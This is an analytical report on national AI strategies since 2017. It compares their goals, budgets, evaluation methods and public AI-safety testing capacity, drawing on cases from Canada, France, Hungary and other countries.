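# National AI strategies since 2017: what they promised, what they delivered and how much safety capacity they built

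## What national AI strategies are and how their results can be judged

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence, which sets goals and usually names measures and money for reaching them. Since 2017, more than 60 countries have issued one. Most of these governments wanted stronger research, faster use of AI by companies and a better place in international competition. Some also set out to test AI systems for danger or to regulate them. A few governments run programmes that serve the same purpose without calling them a strategy, and a comparison has to include those programmes and note that they lack the name.

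Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* lists five recurring goals: AI research, access to data, the ethics of algorithms, the governance of AI and its use in public services. Research and data were the most common. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* shows how a government can fund such goals. Its first phase, from 2017, had C$125 million for university chairs, training and three research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The government's 2021 budget added C$443.8 million, including C$208 million over ten years for academic talent and research, C$60 million to help the three institutes turn research into products, C$40 million for computing capacity and C$8.6 million for technical standards.

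Newer plans put more weight on adoption, meaning the uptake of AI by businesses and public bodies. According to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, about two-thirds of EU member states have schemes to help firms adopt AI. Strategies also cover regulation, but mostly by promising it. A strategy seldom changes anyone's legal duties by itself, because parliament still has to pass the promised law.

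Canada and China both published plans in 2017, and France followed in 2018. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) describes three waves of strategies. The earliest focused mainly on scientific leadership and industrial competitiveness. Those of 2018 to 2020 added ethics, the workforce and public services, and those of 2021 to 2025 dealt more with risk management, international coordination and implementation. The paper counts over 60 countries with strategies by 2025. In March 2025 the database *National AI policies & strategies* (OECD.AI, 2021) held more than 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU, but it counts individual policies, so a country can appear in it without having a strategy.

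By then the early movers were already on their second or third version. France announced a second phase in November 2021 and a third in February 2025. On 4 June 2026 Canada released a new plan, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, with more than C$2 billion in programmes. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) points out that the plan combines new measures with ones the government had already announced. Adding up the totals of successive plans therefore risks counting some money twice.

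### Safety capacity and two ways of counting it

Safety capacity is a state's ability to find out whether AI systems are dangerous and to act on what it finds. It consists of money, skilled staff, access to the systems, and legal powers.

Money is the easiest part of a strategy to see. In its 2026 plan, the Government of Canada promised C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that evaluates AI models and researches their risks.

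A strategy can have a large budget and few staff. France ran a strategy worth more than €1 billion through a national coordinator with essentially one deputy, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the country's independent auditor of public spending. That small team coordinated the whole strategy and did no testing. Safety work needs people such as engineers who can build a simulated computer network and test whether a model can break into it. They are scarce, and AI companies want them too.

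Access means that those engineers get the system itself, in a useful form and in time. A tester who receives a model weeks before its release, with some of its safeguards switched off, can learn things that a paying customer cannot. In the Canadian plan, the government commits to working with frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to counter cyber and national security threats. Such cooperation may well bring access, but it lasts only as long as both sides want it.

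Legal powers matter when a company refuses to cooperate. A regulator in the strict sense, a public authority that can demand information, order changes or impose penalties, could require a developer to hand over its test results or hold back a model. Canada's plan promises new privacy and online safety laws, which might eventually give a regulator some authority over chatbots, but it discusses frontier developers only as companies to work with.

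These four parts resemble an older classification, which Azin and Zandhessami summarize, that groups policy instruments by the resource a government uses: information, legal authority, money or organization. They should be kept apart because one cannot replace another. A well-funded laboratory cannot test anything if it has no models to examine. If it finds a dangerous fault in a model but the state has no legal powers, it can only ask the developer to repair the fault.

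How much safety capacity a strategy funds depends heavily on what counts as safety. A narrow definition covers only testing, safety research and oversight of advanced AI. A broad one adds standards, ethics guidance and research on trustworthy AI. Canada's 2026 plan lists both kinds of item together. The C$50 million for the safety institute counts under either definition, but a certification label for trustworthy AI products and renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada count only under the broad one.

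A standards grant pays for people to agree on written technical norms, such as how a company should document its systems. A team that tests frontier models finds out whether a particular model can help somebody attack a power grid. There is a fair case for counting the grant as safety work, since testers and certifiers need agreed norms to measure against, and this is how the Canadian government justifies it. But the broad count would rise if a government doubled its spending on standards and ethics guidance every year, even if no public employee ever examined a frontier model.

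A strategy's safety share is its funding for safety capacity divided by its total funding. For Canada's 2021 budget, the broad count gives C$8.6 million out of C$443.8 million, or about 2 percent. The published breakdown identifies no funding that qualifies under the narrow count, although some of the C$208 million for research may have paid for safety research. Such uncertainty is typical, so a percentage means little unless it is clear which count was used.

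The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 30 of 36 countries have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. These institutions oversee how ministries and agencies use AI, and a country can have one without being able to test a frontier model.

### How evaluators judge industrial policy

National AI strategies consist mostly of industrial policy, that is, public support for particular technologies or industries. Governments have methods for evaluating this support, but the OECD's *Industrial Policy Handbook* notes that public evaluations of industrial policy instruments remain rare across OECD member countries. Nevison (2025), in *A Model Evaluation Framework for Industrial Policy in Canada*, complains that too many of the existing evaluations deal with process and operations and leave out the information needed for funding decisions.

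The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, distinguishes three kinds. A process evaluation examines whether officials delivered a measure as intended. An impact evaluation estimates what difference the measure made, and a value-for-money evaluation weighs that difference against the cost.

All of them start from a logic model, a chain that runs from inputs (money, people, rules) through activities and outputs (what the programme delivers) to outcomes (what changes as a result). Evaluators use it to decide what to measure. Canada, for example, aims to raise business use of AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. One chain behind that goal runs from training money to courses, from courses to employees who can use AI tools, and from there to firms that use them. Each step rests on an assumption. In its strategy, the government cites a Statistics Canada finding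 that 78 percent of non-adopting firms do not see how AI would benefit the goods or services they provide. If that is the real obstacle, adoption might barely rise even if teachers deliver every course on schedule. The UK government advises evaluators to write down such possible reasons for failure at the start, so that they know what to check.

If adoption does reach 60 percent, the evaluator still needs to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the policy. Canadian firms were taking up AI before the 2026 plan existed, and 14.5 percent were planning to use it by the middle of that year. Comparing adoption before and after the plan would attribute the whole rise to the strategy, including the part that cheaper and better AI models would have caused anyway. For this reason, the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates before-and-after designs as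 a weak estimate of the counterfactual, particularly with only one data point on each side.

The better method is to compare people or firms that received support with similar ones that did not. According to the *Magenta Book*, this works best when evaluators can isolate a measure from others, when the measure stays the same over time, and when it aims at a single outcome that appears soon. A national AI strategy meets none of these conditions. It bundles dozens of measures, changes as the technology changes, and covers the entire country, which leaves no untreated group for comparison. Single instruments within it, such as a grant competition with winners and losers, are often easier to evaluate this way. For the strategy as a whole, evaluators mostly have to check each link in the logic model and rule out other explanations. This gives weaker evidence that the strategy caused the results,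 but it is quite good at showing which link failed.

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have occurred without the policy. The OECD warns that a policy can lose additionality through windfalls, where companies take public money for something they were going to do anyway, and through crowding out, where public money displaces private investment. Evaluators spent years studying France's tax credit for research and development, which is much older than its AI strategy. They found that, on average, firms spent at least one additional euro on research for every euro of public cost. The effect was strong for small and medium-sized firms but statistically insignificant for large ones. Additionality matters for safety work too. If a state laboratory repeats tests that a developer has already run on its own model, the only additional result is whatever the developer missed or would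 have kept to itself.

An evaluator first has to know how much money there was. Public money passes through four stages. It is announced when a politician includes it in a speech or plan, programmed when it enters a budget, committed when the state legally assigns it to a recipient, and paid when the recipient receives it. The *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a similar sequence under other names, in which budget authority permits obligations and obligations lead to outlays.

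The second phase of the French strategy shows how far apart the stages can lie. The Cour des comptes traced the state's contribution up to 30 June 2025:

| Stage | Amount | Share of the announced sum |
|---|---|---|
| Announced (November 2021) | €1,500 million | 100% |
| Programmed | €1,055 million | 70% |
| Committed | €830 million | 55% |
| Paid | €289 million | 19% |

The Cour gives the rate of spending as 35 percent, which is correct as a share of the committed money, but the rate is 27 percent as a share of the programmed money. Sometimes programmed money is never committed, as with the €128 million the state programmed in the first phase for higher education below doctoral level.

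The word "invested" in official documents tends to obscure these distinctions. In February 2025, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a file from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, a committee of French ministers, put the amount "invested" in research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The Cour's figures for the two phases add up to about €2.6 billion programmed at the outset but only €2.1 billion committed by mid-2025. Even the Cour uses the word in a chapter heading for the €1.1 billion that the state had only programmed for the second phase.

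### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a government announces a laboratory to test frontier models, with 100 million over four years and a staff of 80. Parliament budgets 70 million, and the ministry legally commits 50 million. After two years the laboratory has received 15 million and employs 20 people. Two of the five leading developers let it test their models before release. The testers find a dangerous capability in one model, and the developer fixes the problem before releasing the model.

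| Link in the chain | How it can fail | Evidence that would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The government never promises a laboratory | The text of the strategy |
| Funding | The money stays in a speech, or gets stuck on its way to the laboratory | Budget laws, records of commitments and payments, audits |
| Staffing | Posts stay empty, or go to people who cannot build tests | Staff numbers, qualifications, turnover |
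| Access | Developers send no models, or send them after release | Access agreements, dates in test reports |
| Use | The testers report a danger and nobody acts | Changes by the developer, orders from a regulator |
| Additionality | The developer would have found the fault by itself | Comparison with the developer's own tests |

The strategy alone reveals no problem with this laboratory. The budget shows a shortfall of 30 percent, and the payment records show that only 15 of the promised 100 million have arrived. The list of access agreements shows that the laboratory has no access to three of the five leading developers, which more money would not necessarily change. A ranking that awards a point for having a testing laboratory would count this one as a success despite these problems.

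However, the small payments do not prove that the laboratory was useless, since it did catch a fault. Whether that counts as an achievement depends on the last row, which is the hardest to find evidence for. Developers do not always publish their internal tests, and a laboratory may have good reason to keep a dangerous finding secret. When nothing is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory is doing nothing or working well.

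### Two separate questions

Whether a strategy met its own goals should be judged separately from whether it built safety capacity, which the government may never have promised. Canada's 2017 programme set out to attract and train researchers. It would be unfair to call it a failure because it produced no team for testing frontier models, especially since hardly any government was thinking about such teams at the time. But success in recruiting researchers would not show that Canada could find out whether a given model was dangerous.

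Grading strategies only by their own goals would also reward governments for leaving safety out. The invented government above, with 20 of its 80 testers in place, would get a poor mark, while a neighbour that promised nothing on safety and did nothing about it could not fail, even though it had less capacity.

Judging a strategy against its goals is difficult because the goals can change. After ChatGPT appeared, French officials revised the second phase of their strategy, adding support for generative AI, which the 2021 plan had not foreseen, and cutting other items. These changes departed from the 2021 plan, but the Cour des comptes treats much of the revision as a sensible adjustment. Stated goals are also not always the real ones. Brookings found that some countries declared an interest in AI for public services but lacked the conditions to support it, and suspected that they had other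 motives.

The second question concerns the whole state, so the answer has to include institutes and regulators that a government funded outside its strategy. These add to safety capacity but not to the strategy's safety share, so a low share does not prove that a country is unprepared. There is no agreed level at which capacity is sufficient. Analysts can compare countries with each other, or compare what a state's testers can examine with what developers are releasing. A country may do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

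## What the strategy documents promised

Most governments mention safety, ethics or trust in their AI strategies, but few make commitments about them that an outsider could later check. The evidence for this comes mainly from researchers who code the documents, meaning they read many strategies with the same list of questions and record the answers.

### Goals and the instruments behind them

Azin and Zandhessami had two people code each strategy for twelve kinds of goal and ten kinds of policy instrument, such as research grants or regulations. They then gave every pair of goal and instrument a score from 0 to 3. A pair scored 0 if the strategy lacked one of the two, 1 if both appeared without any connection, 2 if the text implied a connection, and 3 if the government explained how the instrument would serve the goal. The coders agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for finding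 goals and instruments and 0.72 for the scores. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when two coders always agree.

Economic competitiveness was a goal in 95 percent of the strategies, and ethical or responsible AI was a goal in 85 percent. The strategies usually backed competitiveness with research funding and explained how the money would help, but they often gave ethical goals only a vague policy instrument or none at all. This was the most common mismatch between goals and instruments in the study.

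The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The two researchers describe their sample as 15 to 20 strategies and list 20, none later than 2021, yet they draw conclusions about strategies up to 2025. They report that 68 percent of countries firmly connect ethics with regulation. That would be 13.6 countries out of 20, so the percentage must have a different base, which they do not give. None of the twelve goals covers testing or controlling advanced AI, which is a bigger problem for questions about safety. A government that wanted to examine frontier models and one that wanted a code of conduct for hospital software could both have been counted under ethics.

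A strategy can be consistent without being ambitious. Canada's 2017 plan had few aims beyond research and competitiveness, but it was among the four most consistent, along with those of Finland, Germany and the UK.

Brookings compared the strategy texts with conditions in each country. Its analysts treated statements as signals and sorted them by whether the government had sent them deliberately and whether other evidence supported them. They judged the signals on research and data to be deliberate and well supported. For ethics and governance, they found supporting conditions in the countries but little stated intention in the plans, which is nearly the reverse of what Azin and Zandhessami found. Different samples or definitions may explain the disagreement, but Brookings gives neither counts nor coding rules, so readers can't tell which.

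Brookings also found that democracies with less mature technology, such as New Zealand, Lithuania and Uruguay, were more likely to address ethics and governance than technically advanced ones. The analysts suspect that these countries are trying to catch up and to protect themselves against AI from abroad. If so, the amount of ethics in a strategy is a poor guide to what a state can do about frontier models, because companies mostly build those models in other countries.

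Governments also copy each other. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, argue that many plans try to reproduce the same "AI stack" of computing power, chips, large models and a generic regulatory framework, whatever the country's own industries need. They focus mainly on economic policy, and their data describe private investment, not the wording of plans. But if they are right, a country may have included a chapter on responsible AI only because other countries' strategies had one.

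### What governments chose to measure

A goal can be checked when a government says how it will measure progress. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) looked for indicators to help Brazil revise its own strategy. They started with 56 indicators from a research organization attached to Brazil's science ministry and chose 13 countries for comparison, but excluded South Africa because it had no strategy. They counted how many of the remaining 12 strategies used each indicator, then sorted the indicators by how far their counts were from the average.

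Few strategies used most of the 56 indicators. Even one of the most popular, the AI skills that companies ask for in job advertisements, appeared in only five strategies. Only Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico used indicators systematically. Argentina's government defined more than 70 but named no data source for measuring them.

The researchers dropped rare indicators and added new ones from those five countries, ending with 30. These cover patents, startups, researchers, scholarships, computing centres and public opinion. None measures whether anyone tests AI systems or supervises their developers, and the nearest is "ethical pillars in AI".

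The researchers match the list to the nine themes of the Brazilian strategy and place five indicators under legislation, regulation and ethical use. Besides the ethical pillars, these are the number of AI startups, investment in startups and small firms, the number of companies with AI research departments and the number of companies using AI. By these measures, each new startup would appear as progress on regulation. The strategy also proposes that public agencies buy facial recognition systems only if their rate of false matches stays below a set limit. That rate would be a better indicator, and officials could measure it quite easily.

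The method partly explains this result. It favours indicators that other governments already use. If none of those indicators measures safety, the new list probably won't either.

In *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI*, Aaronson (2022) examined whether governments evaluate their AI programmes. She used the OECD.AI database, where 61 countries and the EU had listed their initiatives by the summer of 2022. After removing blank and duplicate entries, she had 780 initiatives. Governments had marked 48 of these as evaluated, but 28 had no link to an evaluation. Aaronson found four evaluations with a clear method, and only one of them covered an AI strategy, Canada's. The other three covered a Canadian genomics organization, a Danish innovation fund and Norway's data protection authority. Germany had linked to an update of its strategy that contained two pages on progress.

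Only 41 of the initiatives, about 5 percent, had a word such as "trustworthy", "responsible" or "ethical" in their titles. A search of titles misses programmes with plainer names, and governments decide what to enter, so these low numbers partly reflect careless record-keeping. OECD staff also objected that it might be too early to evaluate the initiatives, since most dated from 2019 and 2020. This is a fair point about the newer strategies, but it does not explain why officials marked programmes as evaluated and then had no evaluation to show.

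### Safety goals in six countries

The gap between mentioning safety and promising something specific is easier to see in individual plans. The table lists a central safety goal from the plans of six countries, with an early and a renewed text for the UK, the US, India and Singapore. It leaves out Canada's 2017 programme because that covered research and training. It includes two texts that are not called strategies, a 2020 act of the US Congress and a 2024 Indian spending programme.

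| Plan | Safety goal | Number | Date | Budget | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China 2017 | Ability to assess and control AI security risks | No | 2025 | No | None specific to the goal |
| UK 2021 | Assess long-term risks from AI | No | No | No | Office for AI |
| UK 2025 | Support and expand the AI Safety Institute | No | No | No | AI Safety Institute |
| US 2020 | Voluntary framework for managing AI risks | No | Within two years | Authorized for the agency's AI work as a whole | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
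| US 2025 | Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | No | No | No | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| India 2018 | Ethics councils at new research centres | No | No | No | The centres |
| India 2024 | Tools and guidelines for safe and trusted AI | No | Five-year programme | Its own budget line | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| Singapore 2019 | Test sites for explainable and safe AI | No | No | None disclosed | Coordinating office only |
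| Singapore 2023 | Better security and resilience of AI systems | No | No | None disclosed | Coordinating office only |
| Canada 2026 | Protect Canadians from AI risks and online harms | No | No | C$50 million for the safety institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute, for testing models |

None of the ten goals has a numerical target, although the same governments set such targets for other things. China's State Council wanted the country's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. (Pelissari and colleagues write that the Chinese plan has no quantitative metrics, but they must mean indicators for monitoring it.) The UK's 2025 plan would expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030, and Singapore's 2023 strategy aims for 15,000 AI practitioners.

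China's plan called for the country to have the beginnings of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control security risks. This was an unusual goal for a 2017 plan. However, the State Council did not define this ability, so the deadline could pass without anyone being able to tell whether China had met it. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the goal could refer to dangerous systems, cyberattacks or threats to political control.

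The American act of 2020 is the easiest of the ten to check. Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to produce a framework for managing AI risks within two years, and the agency published one in January 2023, about when it was due. But companies are free to ignore the framework. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 gives a centre in the Commerce Department a more serious task, evaluating frontier models for national security risks, but sets no deadline or budget for it.

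Britain moved in a similar direction. In its 2021 strategy, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Few governments had included such a statement in an official plan. The strategy's only action on it was to have the Office for AI, a small unit, coordinate the assessment of such risks across government. By 2025 Britain had an institute that tested models, and the new plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, recommended continuing to support and expand it. In both countries the newer document is harder to check than one might expect, but unlike the earlier one, it names people whose job is to test frontier models.

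India and Singapore mostly kept to softer measures. India's 2024 programme has a separate part for safe and trusted AI, which largely covers tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines. Singapore's 2023 strategy includes red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a market for testing and certification services. Most of these measures belong in the broad count of safety capacity, though red teaming could belong in the narrow one, depending on which systems the testers examine.

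Canada is the only one of the six to make protection the first pillar of its plan. The Government of Canada lists eleven intended outcomes, seven of which include a number or a date, such as up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a supercomputer by the same year. The first outcome on the list, protecting Canadians and particularly children, has neither. The plan supports this promise with money for the safety institute, but the list gives no way to tell when Canadians are sufficiently protected.

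The government argues that trust makes adoption possible, which may explain why protection comes first. It cites a survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. This reasoning treats safety partly as a means of getting more people to use AI. But trust and safety don't always rise together. A good information campaign might raise trust without making any system safer, and a laboratory that published a serious fault in a popular model would probably lower it.

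None of the ten goals includes a commitment such as examining every frontier model before its release in the country, or publishing how many models the government had asked for and how many it had received. Either would be better than a crude count. Leaving out a count is not always a defect, because a government that promised to test 20 models a year might run 20 shallow tests when five thorough ones would have been more useful.

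### Hungary, goal by goal

A strategy's text shows a government's top priorities and whether it made commitments that can be checked. Finding out what happened next requires checking each goal against results, as *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) did for Hungary's 2020 strategy.

The strategy has 71 goals. Ferenczy selected 22 of them, preferring the specific and measurable ones, and searched for evidence of each up to February 2025. The study then compares Hungary with Singapore on four dimensions: how well the goals fit together, who was in charge, whether the government kept to a timetable, and how much money there was. Five of the goals give an idea of the results:

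| Goal | Deadline | What Ferenczy found |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with a capacity of 5 petaflops | March 2022 | In operation by the end of 2022 |
| Funding for AI startup centres | July 2021 | Published in January 2021; no information on whether the centres help |
| AI course for 100,000 people | Start in November 2020 | Online since May 2020; no information on how many finished it |
| Centre for AI regulation and ethics | October 2020 | Founded at a Budapest university; no website or publications |
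| Rating system for health apps | June 2021 | No sign that it exists |

Hungary did best on goals that required buying a machine or issuing a call for funding. There is least evidence of progress on the two goals closest to safety, the ethics centre and the rating system. The state launched the course but later lost its web address, and a gambling company took it over and kept the old design and logos.

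Ferenczy could not find a budget for half of the 22 goals. The budgets for the rest add up to an estimated €4.65 billion of public investment, but this total greatly overstates spending on AI. The three goals of smart electricity grids, a digital identity system and digital health services make up 97 percent of it. The grid figure includes about €1.39 billion that the energy company E.ON announced for its own network, and it counts a €102 million EU grant twice. Without E.ON's investment and the duplicate grant, the total is about €3.2 billion.

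Most of what remains is not for AI either. The figure for digital identity is essentially the budget of Hungary's whole digital development programme. The spending table lists €160 million for digital health beside the goal of rating health apps, which makes that goal look like one of the best funded in the strategy, but the rating system never appeared. The three big items account for all but about €124 million, of which €29 million was for irrigation at the national stud farm. Expressing a safety budget as a percentage of the €4.65 billion would therefore be meaningless.

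Two well-placed informants gave Ferenczy different accounts of who was in charge. The ministry responsible for the strategy was reorganized in 2022 and dissolved soon afterwards, and its tasks went to several other ministries. Tibor Gulyás, who had helped to shape the strategy as a deputy state secretary, said that this did not weaken its implementation. Roland Jakab, the president of the coalition of companies, universities and public bodies that had drafted it, said that nobody had both the mandate and the authority to see it through. The strategy called for a review every two years. Gulyás said that officials had reviewed it thoroughly, and they may well have, but by February 2025 the government had not published any review for outsiders to use.

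Singapore does better in the comparison. Each of its five national projects from 2019 had steps for 2022, 2025 and 2030, the same minister remained responsible when the government reorganized its digital agencies, and a second strategy followed in 2023. But Ferenczy did not check whether Singapore had reached its goals, so the study largely compares Hungary's results with Singapore's plans. Many of Singapore's early goals were also harder to measure than Hungary's, so how precisely a country writes its targets does not determine how steadily it pursues them.

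One student carried out the study using public sources and two conversations, and used ChatGPT for language, structure and literature summaries. No second coder checked the judgements. The lack of a website is also weak evidence that an ethics centre did nothing, since its lawyers could have been advising ministries in private. Still, the method takes few resources and revealed problems that a count of goals and instruments would have missed, such as those with the ethics centre, which had a date and a clear purpose on paper.

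### Signals and contracts

One reasonable objection to this scoring is that a strategy may be meant to tell ministries, universities, companies and other governments where the country is heading, so that they can adjust their own plans, rather than to bind the government. Hungary's coalition brought together more than 300 members, and that may have been useful even if half of the goals came to nothing. Governments also need room to change course, as France did after ChatGPT appeared, and Hungary's strategy also predates ChatGPT. Canada's government calls "a commitment to dynamism" part of its strategy.

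This defence works better for research and adoption than for safety. If a government announces that it wants more AI researchers, a university can open a new course without knowing the exact budget. Safety testing depends on a few companies handing over their models. Those companies need to know who will do the testing, when, and what happens if the testers find a problem, and they can't learn that from a general statement of concern.

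Signals also have to be believable. Brookings uses the example of a used-car dealer who praises a car's reliability but refuses to give a warranty. A budget line, a named institution or a legal deadline works like the warranty, because going back on it would at least embarrass the government. Even someone who reads strategies purely as signals therefore has reason to look for the same commitments as someone who reads them as contracts. Britain's sentence about artificial general intelligence had no such backing in 2021. The government founded a testing institute two years later, but nobody could have predicted that from the text.

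## What official evaluations found in France, Canada and elsewhere

Official evaluators can read payment records and contracts and question the officials in charge, while researchers who code strategy texts see only what a government wrote. In France, the Cour des comptes, the independent auditor, examined the first two phases of the national strategy. In Canada, the ministry that runs the strategy evaluated the second phase itself. Both credited their governments with strengthening AI research but reported slow progress in getting ordinary firms to use AI.

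### France's first phase

The Cour des comptes opened its investigation in February 2025. Between March and May, its auditors examined records at about twenty public bodies and interviewed some fifty people at length. They then sent their provisional findings to the organizations concerned and heard several of them in September, before a panel of judges finalized the text. This procedure lets officials correct mistakes, but it is less suited to identifying what caused a result, because the auditors describe no survey of firms and no comparison between organizations that got money and similar ones that did not.

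President Emmanuel Macron had announced the strategy in March 2018, after a mission led by the mathematician Cédric Villani listed what France should do about AI. He named four aims: research and training, open data, support for the industries that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. In practice the state concentrated on research, and about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely undone in 2025. The shift is visible in the money for the first phase, which ran from 2018 to 2022:

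| Area | Programmed at the outset | Committed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Research | €445 million | €588 million |
| Defence and security | €410 million | €366 million |
| Public services and data | €154 million | €204 million |
| Economy | €390 million | €114 million |
| Higher education below the doctorate | €128 million | €0 |
| Total | €1,527 million | €1,272 million |

Research received about a third more than planned, while support for the wider economy fell by 71 percent. These figures are reconstructions, because the officials responsible had kept no complete record of the spending and had great difficulty producing consistent numbers for the auditors. Nobody could establish a reliable total for the private money that was supposed to accompany the public funds.

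The research money produced results that are easy to count. Four institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and the Côte d'Azur, hosted 150 research chairs (funded positions for leading researchers). Inria, the national computer science institute that coordinated this part of the strategy, estimates that the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers in four years and trained more than 13,000 people a year. A new public supercomputer, Jean Zay, opened in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops (16 quadrillion calculations per second) and reached 37 by mid-2022. Demand exceeded capacity after every expansion.

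The Cour des comptes had already evaluated this research programme in April 2023, and concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind. A count of chairs cannot establish that, since some of the researchers would have worked in France anyway. The auditors also found weaknesses. The jury chose the institutes in April 2019, but they only got going in 2021. Only 8 percent of the chairs were international, and efforts to attract researchers from abroad fell short of the state's ambitions. The BigScience project produced Bloom, a language model that performed about as well as GPT-3, but nobody brought together the companies and money to turn it into something like ChatGPT.

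The auditors criticised the international jury for looking more at the projects than at the institutions behind them, and in the process turning down Paris-Saclay, one of the country's major universities. Paris-Saclay built up a centre outside the scheme, with the help of some individually funded chairs, and won a place in the second phase. There it lined up private money worth 220 percent of its state grant, compared with 20 to 36 percent for three of the four original institutes. Its grant was much smaller than two of theirs, which inflates the percentage. A single university proves little, but the case suggests that a strong university could manage without the institute label.

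Outside research, the results were weaker. The state committed about €80 million to a platform meant to gather the health records of patients treated in France so that researchers could use them, partly for AI. Officials stored the data with an American cloud company. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, observed that American intelligence services might ask for access. The government promised to move the platform to a European provider within two years but did not. In January 2022 it withdrew its request to hold a copy of the main health databases because it expected the data protection authority to refuse. The platform had money, staff and a legal mandate, but without the data it worked much more slowly than intended.

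The economy ministry had evaluated another scheme itself, a dozen competitions in which companies and public agencies posed problems for AI developers to solve. The sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. The ministry said this was because nobody had rigorously tested whether the solutions were robust. This is one of the few findings in the French record that link a lack of testing to an economic cost.

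Another programme dealt directly with testing, specifically how to secure and certify AI in critical systems such as those in aircraft or cars. It belongs in the broad count of safety capacity. The industrial platform Confiance.ai put more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online, and the French standards association coordinated the country's work on AI standards. When its coordinators left, the programme lost momentum and the monitoring of its money and results became patchy.

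### A main aim with one percent of the budget

The state launched the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first. Officials had gradually stopped collecting the indicators that were meant to track the first phase, and they agreed on new ones only in 2024. By then the central aim was to spread AI through the economy, although nobody had clearly written this down. The Cour des comptes lists four priorities with their budgets and indicators:

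| Priority | Programmed | Share | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | €687.9 million | 65% | People with a degree or certificate in AI; international research ranking |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | €221.0 million | 21% | Money raised by French AI startups |
| Generative AI | €136.2 million | 13% | Money raised by French AI startups |
| Adoption by firms | €10.0 million | 1% | Share of firms with more than ten people that use AI |

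The last row shows the main aim. The other three were also supposed to serve it, since firms need trained people and products they can buy, but only one scheme, IA Booster, helped firms directly. Through it, the public investment bank Bpifrance advised small and medium-sized companies on using AI. The government had planned €25 million for the scheme but cut this to €10 million in 2023, reasoning that investing in promising AI startups would spread the technology further.

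Participation in IA Booster fell at each stage. More than 20,000 people took part in its online seminars and courses, and almost 1,000 firms used a self-assessment tool. About 700 firms paid part of the cost of an individual diagnosis lasting two to three months, and an adviser then drew up a plan for about 120 of them. A last step, in which an adviser would have helped the firm try out the chosen system, never happened because there was no money for it. Every diagnosis identified simple and cheap uses of AI, but this is weak evidence of success because a consultant whose task is to find a use for AI will usually find one. The number of firms that ended up with a working system would be a better measure. The national coordinator's office itself considered the results mixed, because the scheme could not grow to the size required and did not clearly correct a market failure.

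The Cour des comptes concluded that the expected acceleration had not taken place. The evidence that the state did little is good, but the evidence on how much firms used AI is weaker. The strategy aimed for 7 percent of firms with more than ten people to use custom-built AI in 2025, and 15 percent to use off-the-shelf AI. The auditors cite a government plan that put adoption among small and mid-sized firms at 13 percent, and a June 2025 Bpifrance survey in which 32 percent of managers said their firms used AI. The target, the plan and the survey all use different definitions. The auditors also note that France was among the five countries where people used AI most, which they attribute partly to informal channels. The strategy may have failed even though people and firms adopted AI without its help.

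Most of the money moved slowly, and by June 2025 the French state had paid out little more than a quarter of what it had planned to spend. The largest scheme, which turned nine university groups into centres for AI research and teaching, is an example of how the delays arose. The government announced it in November 2021 and the universities submitted their bids about a year later, but the government did not commit any money until November 2024. Any investment above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which alone took several months, and officials liked to save announcements for annual events such as the Vivatech trade fair. Meanwhile, the government cut the scheme from €450 million to €360 million and from seven years to five. The first official results are due in 2026.

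The extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer went much faster. The government announced it in June 2023, committed €40 million that December and had paid almost all of it by mid-2025. By then, the machine's capacity had risen from 37 to 126 petaflops. Without this purchase, the government would have paid out 15 percent of the money it committed to generative AI, instead of 46 percent. As in Hungary, the state was better at buying a machine than at running a programme with many participants.

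### The coordinator's account

The official who had coordinated the strategy since January 2023 gave a more favourable account in ActuIA, a French publication on AI, in December 2024. The article covers much of the same ground as the audit, which appeared eleven months later. According to the coordinator, France had only one company working on generative foundation models when ChatGPT became popular. By the end of 2024, after the government had revised the strategy, it had more than a dozen, including Mistral. OpenAI and other foreign firms had also decided to set up in France.

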